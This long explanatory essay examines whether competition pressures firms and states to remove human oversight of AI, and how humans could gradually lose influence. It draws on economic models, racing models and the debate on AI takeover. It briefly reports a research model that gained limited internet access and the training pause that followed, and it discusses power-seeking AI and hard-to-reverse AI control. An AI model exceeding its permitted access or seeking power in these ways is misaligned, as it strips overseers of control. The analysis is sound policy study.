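Participants in online debates about AI safety have discussed another way out, separating competition from decisions about what to value. People would let loyal AI systems earn money, fight wars and keep them safe, and would take as long as they needed to work out what they wanted. They could then tell the systems how to use the accumulated wealth and power. Competition would still affect who had more resources, but it wouldn't change anyone's goals.

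Critics object that keeping AI systems loyal would slow a group's growth. Each generation of systems will help design the next, and the group would have to check whether the new systems share its values, while a less careful group could skip the checks. As with the lesson firms, even a small lasting difference in growth would eventually reduce the careful group's share to almost nothing. To keep its position, it would need either checks that slowed it much less or an agreement that protected its share.

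Competition is also hard to keep out of people's thinking. People need to talk to others to work out what they want, but a rival's AI could use the same conversations to manipulate them. Competition also sometimes corrects mistakes, because a society that reasons badly today may fall behind and change course. A society that AI protected from every consequence of its mistakes might stay deluded for good. Supporters of the proposal reply that competition doesn't correct mistakes reliably and that careful people could build in checks of their own, but critics doubt that anyone yet knows how to do this.

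If a state followed this plan, AI would run its army and most of its economy, so the plan wouldn't preserve human-run organizations. It would preserve human influence only if the AI systems stayed loyal and people could still direct them.

### How large an advantage would threaten a state?

An old military rule of thumb holds that an attacker needs about three times the defender's strength. On that rule, conquest becomes feasible when

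relative size of the attacker × its advantage from AI > 3

An attacker the same size as its target would need delegation to make its forces more than three times as effective to win. An attacker 2.8 times as large would need an advantage of only 8 percent. A small advantage can therefore decide whether a state survives, but only if the state was already close to defeat. A state that faces an attacker ten times its size already depends on allies, nuclear weapons or norms to survive.

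Delegation could also threaten a state by making a rival's economy grow faster. The table shows how long an AI-run economy would take to become 20 times as large as a human-run one, roughly South Korea's lead over North Korea. The two economies start at the same size, and the human-run one grows by 2 percent a year.

| Annual growth of the AI-run economy | Years until it is 20 times as large |
|---|---|
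| 3 percent | about 310 |
| 5 percent | about 100 |
| 10 percent | about 40 |
| 30 percent | about 12 |

Assadi notes that the Industrial Revolution raised Britain's share of the world economy from about 1 percent to about 15 percent, and that a similar acceleration could raise a country's share from 15 percent to 95 percent. If that country grew by 30 percent a year and the rest of the world by 2 percent, the increase would take about 19 years. If several countries accelerated at about the same time, none would gain such a lead.

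Even a lead of that size might not be enough against nuclear weapons. Suppose a state has 100 warheads, and a surprise attack has the same independent chance of destroying each one. If that chance is 95 percent, an average of five warheads survive, and the probability that none survives is 0.6 percent. At 99 percent, the probability that none survives is only 37 percent. The attacker needs a 99.9 percent chance of destroying each warhead to have a 90 percent chance of avoiding retaliation. AI that made missiles slightly easier to find would therefore do little to weaken deterrence. It would be much more dangerous if AI could disable the defender's whole command system at once, because the warheads' chances of survival would no longer be independent.

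In "The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?" (2025), Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani consider whether AI could help an attacker track submarines and mobile launchers, and doubt that it will soon let one nuclear power disarm another. "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states could deter each other from seeking AI dominance because cyberattacks or missiles can cripple a rival's data centers. Attackers would then have the advantage, which would help the states that were behind. It would help them less if the leading state could hide or protect its computers, or if its rivals noticed its progress too late.

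### Surviving states can still delegate

A state in no danger of conquest can still have strong reasons to hand decisions to AI. Governments often settle disputes according to who would probably win a war. Suppose two equally strong states claim a $100 billion gas field and split it evenly. One then lets AI command its forces, which raises its chance of winning a war from 50 to 55 percent, so it can now demand $55 billion. The human-run state still gets $45 billion, but its government has to decide whether keeping humans in command of its forces is worth losing $5 billion.

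If the other state delegates too, the split returns to $50 billion each. Both states have then given up human command and gained nothing. They would have done better to agree to keep people in charge, but each would need to know that the other was keeping its promise.

Checking compliance could be very difficult. Assadi describes a 2015 programming contest, based on an imaginary disarmament treaty, in which entrants had to hide a flaw in software for verifying nuclear warheads. The winning program looked correct but could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead. Inspectors would have even more trouble telling whether a general had really made a decision or had only approved an AI system's recommendation.

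Small seizures of territory put pressure on governments to decide quickly. If a rival's drones can take an uninhabited island in 20 minutes and the cabinet needs six hours to meet, the government may let an AI system decide when to fire. The system could then start a war over an island whose loss would not threaten the state's survival.

Relying on an ally for protection can also pressure a state to hand decisions to AI. A small country might keep people in charge of every ministry and still have to join an ally's AI-run air defense network, which would decide whether a plane over the small country's capital was a threat.

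## Does market concentration ease the pressure to remove human oversight?

If competition pushes firms to hand their decisions to AI, less competition might ease that pressure. A firm with few rivals often earns more than it needs to stay in business. It can spend some of the surplus on people who review AI decisions, even if these reviewers cost more than they save.

In *The singularity as cognitive decoupling* (2023), Beren Millidge writes that "an oligopoly can pay an alignment tax; a competitive equilibrium cannot." The alignment tax is the extra cost of making AI systems do what people want. Like Hendrycks, Millidge expects harsh competition to favor AI systems that seek power. Millidge compares these systems to bacteria, which multiply fast, exchange useful genes and adapt to every niche they can reach.

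Millidge's ideal is a single well-behaved AI system. The next best outcome is a handful of models that power the whole economy, because copies of the same model vary too little for selection to have much effect. But Millidge doubts that the industry will stay concentrated by default. The outcome depends on whether AI gains more from scale or from specialization, and on how much slack there is.

### Profit to spare

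Slack is how far a firm can fall short of its best possible performance and still survive. Suppose a company that sells lessons uses AI to make its decisions. An hour of lessons costs it $100 to produce, or $105 if people review those decisions. The table shows what the company earns per 100 learners in the market, before fixed costs, assuming that any rivals have no reviewers. The rows with two firms use Hotelling's model, where t is the discount that would persuade the student keenest on conversation to accept grammar drills.

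| Market | Profit without reviewers | Profit with reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Many firms selling the same course | $0 | A loss |
| Two firms with similar courses (t = $2) | $100 | $3 |
| Two firms with different courses (t = $20) | $1,000 | $840 |
| One firm that charges everyone $150 | $5,000 | $4,500 |

The number of rivals is a poor guide to whether a company can afford human oversight. A company with only one rival can hardly afford human reviewers if the two sell nearly identical courses, but it can if learners care about the differences between them.

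The monopolist can afford reviewers most easily, but it also gives up the most money by keeping them, at $500, or about three times as much as the company with a distinctive course and one rival. If the monopolist's owners care only about profit, they have a stronger reason to dismiss the reviewers than the other company's owners do.

A firm also needs more slack as oversight becomes more expensive. *The AI Layoff Trap* cites work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who found that giving people enough incentive to oversee AI well becomes prohibitively expensive as the AI becomes more reliable. If effective review added $50 an hour instead of $5, even the monopolist would have no profit left.

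### When each firm bears part of the damage

A monopolist may also hold back because it has no rivals to share the damage it causes. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas apply this idea to layoffs. A firm that replaces workers with AI keeps all the savings, but those workers spend less at every firm in the industry. If there are N equal firms, the one that laid off the workers bears only 1/N of the lost sales.

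Suppose a person costs $1 per task and AI costs 30 cents, so automating a task saves 70 cents. Laid-off workers recover 30 percent of their lost pay elsewhere, and workers spend half of their income on the industry's product. Each automated task therefore costs the industry 35 cents in sales. Automation also gets harder as it proceeds, because firms start with the easiest tasks. With the friction that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas use in their illustrations, each firm automates a share of its tasks equal to

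0.70 − 0.35/N

| Number of firms | Tasks automated | Fall in workers' income | Owners' gain per $1 of original wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 25% | 6.1 cents |
| 2 | 52.5% | 37% | 4.6 cents |
| 7 | 65% | 46% | 1.6 cents |
| Very many | 70% | 49% | 0 cents |

In the most fragmented market, firms automate twice as much as the monopolist, and their owners end up no richer than if nobody had automated anything. No firm can avoid this by not automating, because its rivals' layoffs would still reduce its sales and it would get none of the savings.

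Better AI can make the pressure to automate worse in competitive markets. If AI produces more per task than a person, each firm has an extra reason to automate, because it can take customers from its rivals. But when all the firms automate, none of them gains customers. A monopolist doesn't have this extra reason, because it has no rivals to take customers from.

In March 2026, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas wrote that AI layoffs would have to be larger and faster than they had been so far to erode profits in this way, and that the effect might be too small to detect if laid-off workers found new jobs quickly enough.

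The monopolist still automates a third of its tasks, and it would automate all of them if the friction fell by about two-thirds. Its restraint also depends on workers spending half their income on one industry's product. If they spent 1 percent, which is more realistic for something like language lessons, the monopolist would automate 69.3 percent of its tasks, compared with 70 percent for firms in a fragmented market. A monopoly in one ordinary industry would therefore barely slow automation. The effect would be large only if a few firms dominated much of the economy.

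The model is also about jobs, but similar reasoning applies to oversight if a failure at one firm damages trust in the whole industry. Suppose dropping human review saves a firm $3 million a year and costs its industry $8 million a year in lost customers. A monopolist would bear the whole loss, so it would keep its reviewers. Each of four equal firms would bear only $2 million of the loss it caused, so all four would drop review, and each would end up $5 million a year worse off after bearing its share of all four losses. If the damage instead fell on people who buy nothing from the industry, the monopolist would have no more reason to prevent it than the four firms would.

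A tax could also produce the monopolist's result. With two firms, a tax of 17.5 cents per automated task would make them stop automating at 35 percent. In a very fragmented market, the tax would have to be 35 cents. An agreement covering every firm would also work, but each firm would gain by breaking it. For the same reason, an industry can't easily agree to keep human review unless someone can check for violations and punish them.

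### How many rivals, and how close?

Models of technology races separate the number of competitors from the distance between them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first, and its safety level is the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster.

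Teams also differ from one another in their aims, and e measures their enmity. At e = 0, a team is as happy for a rival to succeed as to succeed itself. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level of

lead ÷ e

up to a maximum of 1, where the lead is its advantage in capability over the second team. At that level, the second team could win only by taking so much risk that it would rather lose. A leader that was any more careful would tempt the second team to overtake it.

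Two bitter rivals (e = 1) therefore face a 90 percent chance of disaster if the leader is ahead by 0.1, while ten face a 40 percent chance if the leader is ahead by 0.6. So a race between two firms can be more dangerous than a race between ten.

Extra teams matter because they tend to reduce the lead. The table shows the average chance of disaster when capabilities are spread at random between 0 and 1.

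| | e = 1 | e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 67% | 42% |
| Five teams | 83% | 67% |

When five teams are bitter rivals, halving their enmity reduces the danger about as much as cutting the number of teams to two. Agreements to share the benefits of AI might therefore reduce the danger as much as mergers, without concentrating power as much.

Knowing more about rivals can also increase the danger. If no team knew how capable anyone was, including itself, two bitter rivals would face a 50 percent chance of disaster instead of 67 percent. If each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. When capabilities range from 0 to 10 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 0.75 percent to 0.04 percent.

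These percentages illustrate the model and don't estimate the real danger. The model's assumptions also favor monopoly, because safety work slows a team down but requires no spending. In the model, a team with no rivals would therefore choose perfect safety, whereas a real company without rivals would still save money by cutting its safety staff.

"Industrial Policy for Advanced AI" (2023), by Mckay Jensen, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Robert Trager, presents a later model that does include spending. Developers divide their money between safety and performance, and a large enough subsidy to one developer can make disaster as unlikely as the government wants. This supports Millidge's claim about slack, but the developer in the model still fears a disaster and spends part of the subsidy on avoiding it.

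### Competition and corner-cutting in other industries

Car emissions tests provide some of the best evidence on whether competition weakens safeguards. In New York State, private garages carry out the tests. Drivers want to pass, and a garage that fails them may lose their repair business, which can be worth thousands of dollars a year. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages.

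Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars. Each additional competitor had a smaller effect than the last, but the effect continued up to the sixth. It was stronger for the cars whose results were easiest to manipulate, which suggests that the garages were being lenient rather than testing cleaner cars. Newly opened garages were the most likely to respond to competition with leniency. Garages were less likely to do so if their customers were less likely to leave.

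Bennett and colleagues also describe similar behavior among liver-transplant centers and bond-rating agencies. Competing transplant centers exaggerated how sick their patients were to move them up the waiting list, and bond ratings rose after a third rating agency entered the market. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes models that link carmakers' emissions to each company's market share and the number of similar cars buyers could choose instead, and it reports that fiercer competition led to more cheating.

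But competition often improves quality when customers want the improvement and can see it. Bennett and colleagues cite studies in which competition led to better health outcomes, more punctual delivery and fuller supermarket shelves. In their reply to Hendrycks, Boudry and Friederich pointed out that airlines have become much safer in a competitive industry.

The effect of competition on human oversight depends on whether customers want that oversight. A patient may well prefer a hospital where a doctor checks the AI system's diagnosis, so competition between hospitals could protect that check. But a borrower who wants a loan today may prefer a bank that lets AI approve it at once, even if careful review would prevent losses that fall on other people. Adding more banks to that market would probably reduce review.

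When a market has only a few competitors, they can also agree to weaken a safeguard. Large diesel cars use a fluid to remove nitrogen oxides from their exhaust, and the tank for it takes up trunk space. BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen coordinated to limit the size of these tanks, which meant less fluid per mile and more pollution. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW together €875 million for colluding with Daimler over exhaust cleaning, but did not fine Daimler because it had revealed the cartel. If the companies had competed on cleaner exhaust, at least one might have fitted a larger tank.

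### The companies at the frontier of AI

Having few competitors does not necessarily give developers of the most capable AI models the slack to keep human oversight. Goldstein and Salib count only three or four developers at the frontier, but they also estimate that followers catch up in about six months. In the racing model, a small lead means little safety, even when there are few teams.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI warned that AGI development could become a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions. It promised to stop competing with any careful project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which set out how it would handle dangerous capabilities, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided, among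 other conditions, that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI thus thought it might one day need to relax its safeguards in response to a rival, even though it had only a few serious ones.

High market share doesn't guarantee that these companies have spare profit either. OpenAI still spends more than it earns, so its spare money comes from investors, who may be less willing to pay for safeguards if the company seems to be falling behind.

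OpenAI nevertheless paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to its "Managing frontier AI risk" (2026). The pause is evidence that OpenAI has some slack, because a firm that would fail if it lost a week could not have done that.

The eleven-day pause is weaker evidence that OpenAI could permanently keep a safeguard that slowed its work. Eleven days is about 6 percent of a six-month lead, and a company level with its rivals would fall behind if it paused. The pause may also have been in OpenAI's commercial interest, since a model that escaped its control could bring lawsuits and drive away customers. A harder test would be a safeguard that slowed every project by a third, year after year, while rivals did without it.

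### What a monopolist does with its freedom

Weaker competition lets owners keep human oversight but doesn't give them a reason to want it. "Enjoying the Quiet Life?" (2003), by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, reports that after some American states reduced the pressure on managers by making hostile takeovers harder, firms there paid higher wages, closed fewer old plants, opened fewer new ones, and became less productive. Managers like these might keep human reviewers to avoid the trouble of dismissing them. But once AI is reliable, they could just as easily let it decide to avoid arguing with the reviewers.

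Investors can press a firm to remove human oversight even if it has no competitors. If the monopolist in the lesson market serves a million learners a year, its reviewers cost it $5 million a year. If investors value the company at ten times its annual profit, dismissing the reviewers would add $50 million to its value, so a buyer who planned to dismiss them could offer up to that much more than the company is currently worth. The owners would have to reject the offer to keep the reviewers, and a company with thousands of shareholders might accept it.

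The threat of new competitors can also leave a monopolist with no spare profit to spend on human oversight. In *Organizing Intelligence*, a single giant AI firm can supply a whole market and still only break even, because an outsider could replace it if it charged more.

*The AI Layoff Trap* includes a case in which the outcome depends on the cost of entry. Suppose a lesson company pays its workers $100 million a year, could replace them all with AI for $30 million, and sells $100 million of lessons a year to people outside the industry. To make layoffs reduce sales as much as possible, suppose also that its workers spend all their wages on lessons and would have no other income if laid off. If the company has no competitors, automating would save it $70 million but lose it $100 million in sales, so it keeps everyone and makes a profit of $100 million.

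If an identical second company opened, each would bear only half of the sales lost through its own layoffs. Both would replace all their workers, and each would earn $20 million a year. If entry cost more than that, the second company would stay out and the monopolist's workers would keep their jobs. If AI made starting a company cheap enough, the second company would enter and neither firm would keep any workers.

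A powerful decision-maker may also consider a harm and still not prevent it. *Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) models a country where automation increases inequality and workers may revolt. Individual firms ignore the effect of their own automation on the risk of revolt. A state that acts for all the owners of capital considers this effect, and would limit automation if that were its only option. But it can also give workers money or repress them. Unless the threat of revolt is quite weak or the country has very little capital, the state prefers repression, which then allows more automation.

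Market concentration could also weaken human oversight. A monopolist that suffers all the damage from a scandal might keep its reviewers, or it might find it cheaper to hide failures and lobby against investigations. Competition lets customers and employees leave for a rival when they learn of such conduct. If the frontier developers merged into one company, the race between them would end, but a few executives would decide how closely people supervised the most capable AI systems. An engineer who objected would have no rival developer to join.

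## Does surviving in a niche preserve human influence?

Human-run producers can stay in business, and even grow, while their share of the economy shrinks to almost nothing. For example, if they start with half of all sales and their sales grow by 2 percent a year while the economy grows by 15 percent a year, their share falls every year.

| Years from the start | Human-run sales | All sales | Human-run share |
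|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 10 | 122 | 809 | 15% |
| 20 | 149 | 3,273 | 4.5% |
| 30 | 181 | 13,242 | 1.4% |

After 30 years, human-run producers sell 81 percent more than they did at the start, and all of them may still be open. That growth matters for paying staff or buying flour. Their 1.4 percent share of total sales matters when the result depends on how much others can spend, as in a lawsuit, a lobbying campaign or a land auction. If both sides spent the same fraction of their sales on lobbying, human-run producers would win about 1.4 percent of the time in a Tullock contest with r = 1, where each side's chance of winning equals its share of total spending.

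Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, finds a similar pattern for human labor. In this model, AI can do any job if it has enough computing power, and computing power grows without limit. Nobody can earn more than the cost of the computing power that would replace them. Average wages end up higher than before AGI, but labor's share of the economy falls toward zero because computing power grows faster than the population. If 1 percent of the world's computing power could replace all human work, workers could earn at most about 1 percent of all income.

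### If human-made goods become expensive

The human-run share doesn't have to shrink if prices change. Suppose human-run producers' output grows by 2 percent a year, but buyers value it enough to keep spending half their money on it. If the price of machine-made goods stays the same, human-made goods must rise in price by about 13 percent a year. An hour of lessons that started at $110 would cost about $4,000 after 30 years. Buyers could afford it because, with a constant population, the average income would be 66 times higher.

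Even a mild taste for human-made goods could have this effect. In a simpler version of the formula from Trammell's essay for Forethought, machine-made goods can give a person up to 10 units of satisfaction and human-made goods at most 1. Someone who has one unit of each spends 9 percent of their budget on human-made goods. That share rises to 52 percent with 5 units of machine-made goods and 99 percent with 10. By then, the person has almost no use for more machine-made goods.

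Trammell still expects the human share to fall, partly because of new products and buyers' limited time. Another reason is that some machine-made goods are useful only relative to what rivals have. An army that doubles its drones gains no advantage if its enemy does the same, so neither side ever has enough. Legal services and marketing can work the same way. If spending on such contests keeps growing, the share spent on human-made goods can fall even if people enjoy concerts as much as before.

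Restrepo is more skeptical about the taste for human work, and assumes that enough computing power can make up for a missing human touch. Even if the taste lasts, most of the money might go to a few star performers. A society could also spend half its income on musicians and nurses without giving them any say over its army.

### Which kinds of influence does a niche sustain?

| Channel | What it depends on | What a niche contributes |
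|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Holding productive property and being able to direct it | Control of small businesses |
| Spending | Having income that sellers want | Wages and profits in proportion to the niche's sales |
| Votes | Legal rights, and a government that can act on the result | Some money and organization for campaigns |
| Strikes | Doing work that others urgently need and can't replace | Little, unless the niche includes such work |
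| Military service | The state's need for soldiers | Nothing |
| Setting norms | Attention and trust | Potentially a lot, if the niche includes schools, newspapers or churches |

Strikes are likely to lose force even if many people keep their jobs. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't. Producing food and energy is probably bottleneck work, while crafts, literature and hospitality are probably supplementary. In Restrepo's model, AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, though people may work alongside it. Only supplementary work stays exclusively human, and that is the work the economy can most easily do without. Nurses might have more leverage than potters if patients refused to be cared for by machines, but Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that a government that seized power could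 use AI workers to defeat strikes.

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and one of Kulveit's co-authors, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in August 2025 that democracy spread because countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power built stronger economies and armies. *Democracy isn’t ready for the AI revolution* argues that autonomous weapons and automated production would make governments less dependent on their people, while AI surveillance would make governments more powerful. Even if human-run businesses such as bakeries thrived, the state still wouldn't need human soldiers.

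Votes don't shrink with market share, since a baker has one vote whether bakeries make up 10 percent of the economy or 0.1 percent. Duvenaud worries that politicians will promise human oversight and then find that competition leaves them no workable way to provide it. The limits on AI in New York and Los Angeles schools show that public pressure can still restrict AI in institutions that competitors can't close. Duvenaud also expects governments to restrict protest if 30 or 40 percent of people have unlimited time for it. A niche would make such restrictions less likely by keeping more people employed, but it would have to be large.

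Influence over norms depends least on money. In an online exchange about gradual disempowerment, Kulveit pointed out that anonymous social media accounts run from India and Pakistan affect what Elon Musk thinks, although Musk is more than ten million times richer than the people behind them. A few human-run newspapers or schools could likewise have influence far out of proportion to their income. But AI systems that own nothing could also shape people's values. Another participant suggested that there is a limit to how engaged people can be, so a pro-human group that paid for 1 percent of AI-made content might make it as engaging as the rest.

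### Voting without deciding anything

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) offer a way to measure influence directly, using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members get their way whenever they agree, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would end that power. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

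Suppose four flour mills set the rules of a grain exchange by majority vote, with each mill's votes proportional to its sales. Humans run one mill, and AIs run the other three, which are equal in size.

| | Human-run mill has 26 percent of the votes | Human-run mill has 24 percent of the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal decisive coalitions | The human-run mill with any one AI-run mill, or all three AI-run mills | Any two AI-run mills |
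| Size of these coalitions | Two or three mills | Two mills |
| How many include the human-run mill | Three out of four | None out of three |

A loss of two percentage points leaves the human-run mill with no influence on any vote, even if its sales have grown the whole time. Its manager still attends every meeting, argues and votes, but whenever the mill's side wins, it would have won without the mill. Requiring the mill's consent for every decision could restore its influence without changing its size, because the mill would then belong to every minimal coalition, even with 1 percent of sales. Moon and Boudreaux similarly recommend that governments consider minimum levels of human participation in decisive coalitions for matters such as elections and war.

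In their model, the erosion of human agency ends when a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. On the grain exchange, this would happen if two of the AI-run mills merged when the human-run mill had 24 percent of the votes. The last coalition could also consist of a few human executives, so measuring who belongs to it is essential. Boudreaux explains in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) that an end state with AI in control would be hard to reverse because the AI systems would have to agree to give power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be expensive.

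People can lose influence when they no longer take part in decisions, when AI systems join the groups that make those decisions, or when AI chooses which options people see. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) proves that someone who can make a series of proposals, adapting each one to the result of the last vote, gets their favorite outcome in many settings, including the division of money.

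For example, three department heads vote on a $90 million budget, and each wants as much as possible for their own department. An AI system drafts the proposals and favors spending on computers.

| Budget, in $ million | Schools | Parks | Roads | Computers | Votes in favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 | – |
| Proposal 1 | 31 | 31 | 0 | 28 | Schools, parks |
| Proposal 2 | 32 | 0 | 1 | 57 | Schools, roads |
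| Proposal 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 87 | Parks, roads |

Every proposal wins a majority, and the three departments end up with $3 million between them. These department heads are shortsighted, but Ali and colleagues' result holds even when voters anticipate later proposals. All the voters in the example are human, so counting the human voters would not reveal the problem. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide and how many tasks each AI system handles. RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess such effects when a new AI model comes out.

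### Does owning capital keep people in charge?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a skeptical response to Kulveit and colleagues, starts from the point that people who lose their jobs could still have influence if they owned the machines. If AI systems do all the work and earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems did earn wages, companies could keep making more of them until their pay fell to the cost of running them, and governments could tax any pay above that cost.

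The post therefore argues that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on AI systems that don't do what people want or end with a few people holding most of the power. The leaders of the United States, China and the biggest AI companies would have truthful AI advisers, so its author doubts that they would compete so hard that they lost control themselves. The author guesses that a future in which well-behaved AI leaves every human without power is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

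Beren Millidge (2024) argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* that ownership is much weaker protection. Before the Industrial Revolution, landowning aristocrats held almost all the capital and controlled politics. They had the money to build the factories and railways, yet within 100 to 200 years they were at best a minor force. Most of the growth went to new businesses, which existing owners found hard to identify or buy into.

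Savers face the same problem today. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, notes that returns are moving toward private companies, especially AI startups, which very rich people can invest in but ordinary retirement savers can't.

Small losses to newcomers also accumulate. If newcomers capture 1 percent of the value in each round of investment, the original owners' share halves after 69 rounds. If they capture half, which Millidge thinks is closer to historical experience, the owners' share falls below 1 percent after seven rounds. Faster growth makes the rounds shorter. Shareholders also have limited control over managers, who know more about the business, and AI managers would know far more. Millidge expects that people could be much richer than today throughout this process.

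But the newcomers in the Industrial Revolution were other people. For humanity as a whole to lose its share, AI systems would have to own wealth themselves or use their owners' wealth for purposes other than their owners'. Millidge proposes to prevent this by stopping AI systems from copying themselves, trading and supporting themselves independently. One commenter on *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, a copy of the essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that well-aligned AI would remove the danger. The commenter reasons that if aristocrats had owned 30 percent of the capital, and 30 percent of all industrialists and workers had been devoted to enriching them, their share would not have fallen.

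Commenters also disagree about how European nobles fared. Some point out that their heirs are still very rich on average. Another replies that most noble families lost their position, and people notice only those that kept it. On either view, the aristocracy is a good example of relative disempowerment, because even the rich heirs no longer govern.

In reply to the skeptical post, Kulveit argued that the danger doesn't require AI to be misaligned in the ordinary sense, because an AI system can faithfully serve an institution whose interests differ from those of the person nominally in charge. For example, Britain's tax authority collects revenue in the king's name, but the king can't decide how to spend it. Owners also depend on the state to enforce their property rights.

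The post's author asked why officials wouldn't foresee this and change the AI systems' goals. Another participant objected that kings didn't lose power quietly, since Charles I of England and Louis XVI of France were beheaded. Those executions make monarchy a better precedent for violent takeover than for gradual loss, although later British kings gave up their remaining powers peacefully.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether AI systems or a few hundred very rich people will make the big decisions. Their forecasts are much closer for someone who owns a small human-run mill. The mill may survive in either case, but its owner has little part in those decisions.

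### A personal AI for everyone

Ordinary people might be able to protect their interests if they had AI systems that were loyal to them. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* suggests that an AI that learned a voter's preferences could act for them on far more issues than anyone has time to study. In Huang and Xiao's simulation, car renters kept about two-thirds of what their assistants saved them, which suggests that such help could be worth having even when sellers use AI too.

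Kulveit's *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* accepts that AI representatives would help people a little but argues that companies and states would have better ones. A company already has better lawyers than most of its customers, but those lawyers are human, so a clever customer can sometimes outwit them. A customer with a cheap AI model would have much less chance against a company that could afford the best model and let it think for longer. Companies could also design their AI systems to work together, whereas individuals' AIs would serve people who want different things.

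How much this matters depends on how well the personal systems cooperate. Suppose a company overcharges 10,000 customers by $20 each. It gains $200,000 and could reasonably spend $50,000 on AI to defend the charge. No single customer would spend more than $20 to fight it. If the customers' AI systems pooled their money, they could spend $150,000, three times as much as the company, and still come out $50,000 ahead if they recovered the full overcharge. One commenter expects AI representatives with shared values to coordinate much better than human negotiators do, which would make such cases easier to bring. Kulveit's research group tried to study bargaining between AI systems of unequal ability but largely stopped for lack of money.

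Kulveit concludes that people would also need something like a state that aims to empower its citizens. Another commenter proposes that the government give every citizen an equally powerful AI representative and have the representatives debate in a giant parliament. That would prevent rich people from buying better representatives, but it relies on a government that wants citizens to have power after it no longer needs their work.

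### Oil states and the Amish

Some governments already depend little on their citizens' work. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) compares a future state funded by AI taxes with rentier states, which get most of their income from resources such as oil. It claims that most citizens of three such states, Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, live in abject poverty because these states have no incentive to look after them.

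Saudi Arabia and Oman are rich by world standards and have spent heavily on jobs and public services for their citizens, so that claim is wrong about them. Their citizens have little power over the government, which makes both countries better examples of relative than absolute disempowerment. But they are weak evidence that oil money causes relative disempowerment, because both were monarchies before they exported oil.

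Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* quotes a blog's prediction that the best outcome with AI would resemble a richer, more unequal and more static Norway. Everyone would live well, but people without a lot of capital would have no chance of affecting the wider world. Norway was a well-established democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which is a hopeful precedent for institutions surviving a change in the government's income. But Norwegians still staff the country's companies, hospitals and army, and Saudi Arabia still needs loyal soldiers and police. A state that could use AI for all of this work would depend on its people less than any oil state does.

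The skeptical post suggests giving every citizen capital that they must invest, and letting them spend only the returns. People would then not need the government to approve their income every year, though they would still need it to protect their property.

The Amish, a Christian group in North America that restricts its use of modern technology, show how well a community can do in a niche. They run farms and workshops, and their population doubles about every 20 years. They refuse military service and rely on courts and police that other people run. In 1972 the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after eighth grade. The ruling protected an important part of their way of life, but judges from outside the community made the decision.

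A similar community could become unable to afford its land if the economy around it grew much faster. Suppose a farm is worth $1 million, earns $60,000 a year and pays a 1 percent property tax, or $10,000. If its income grows by 2 percent a year while land prices rise by 15 percent with the rest of the economy, the tax exceeds the farm's whole income after 15 years, even though the farm is as productive as ever and its customers are still loyal.

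Legislators could exempt the farm from the tax, but they might not want to. Duvenaud expects people to live comfortably for a long time while the machine economy grows, but to be in danger once land or energy becomes scarce. Others might then see a family that keeps an acre for itself as selfish, because the same land and energy could support millions of artificial minds.
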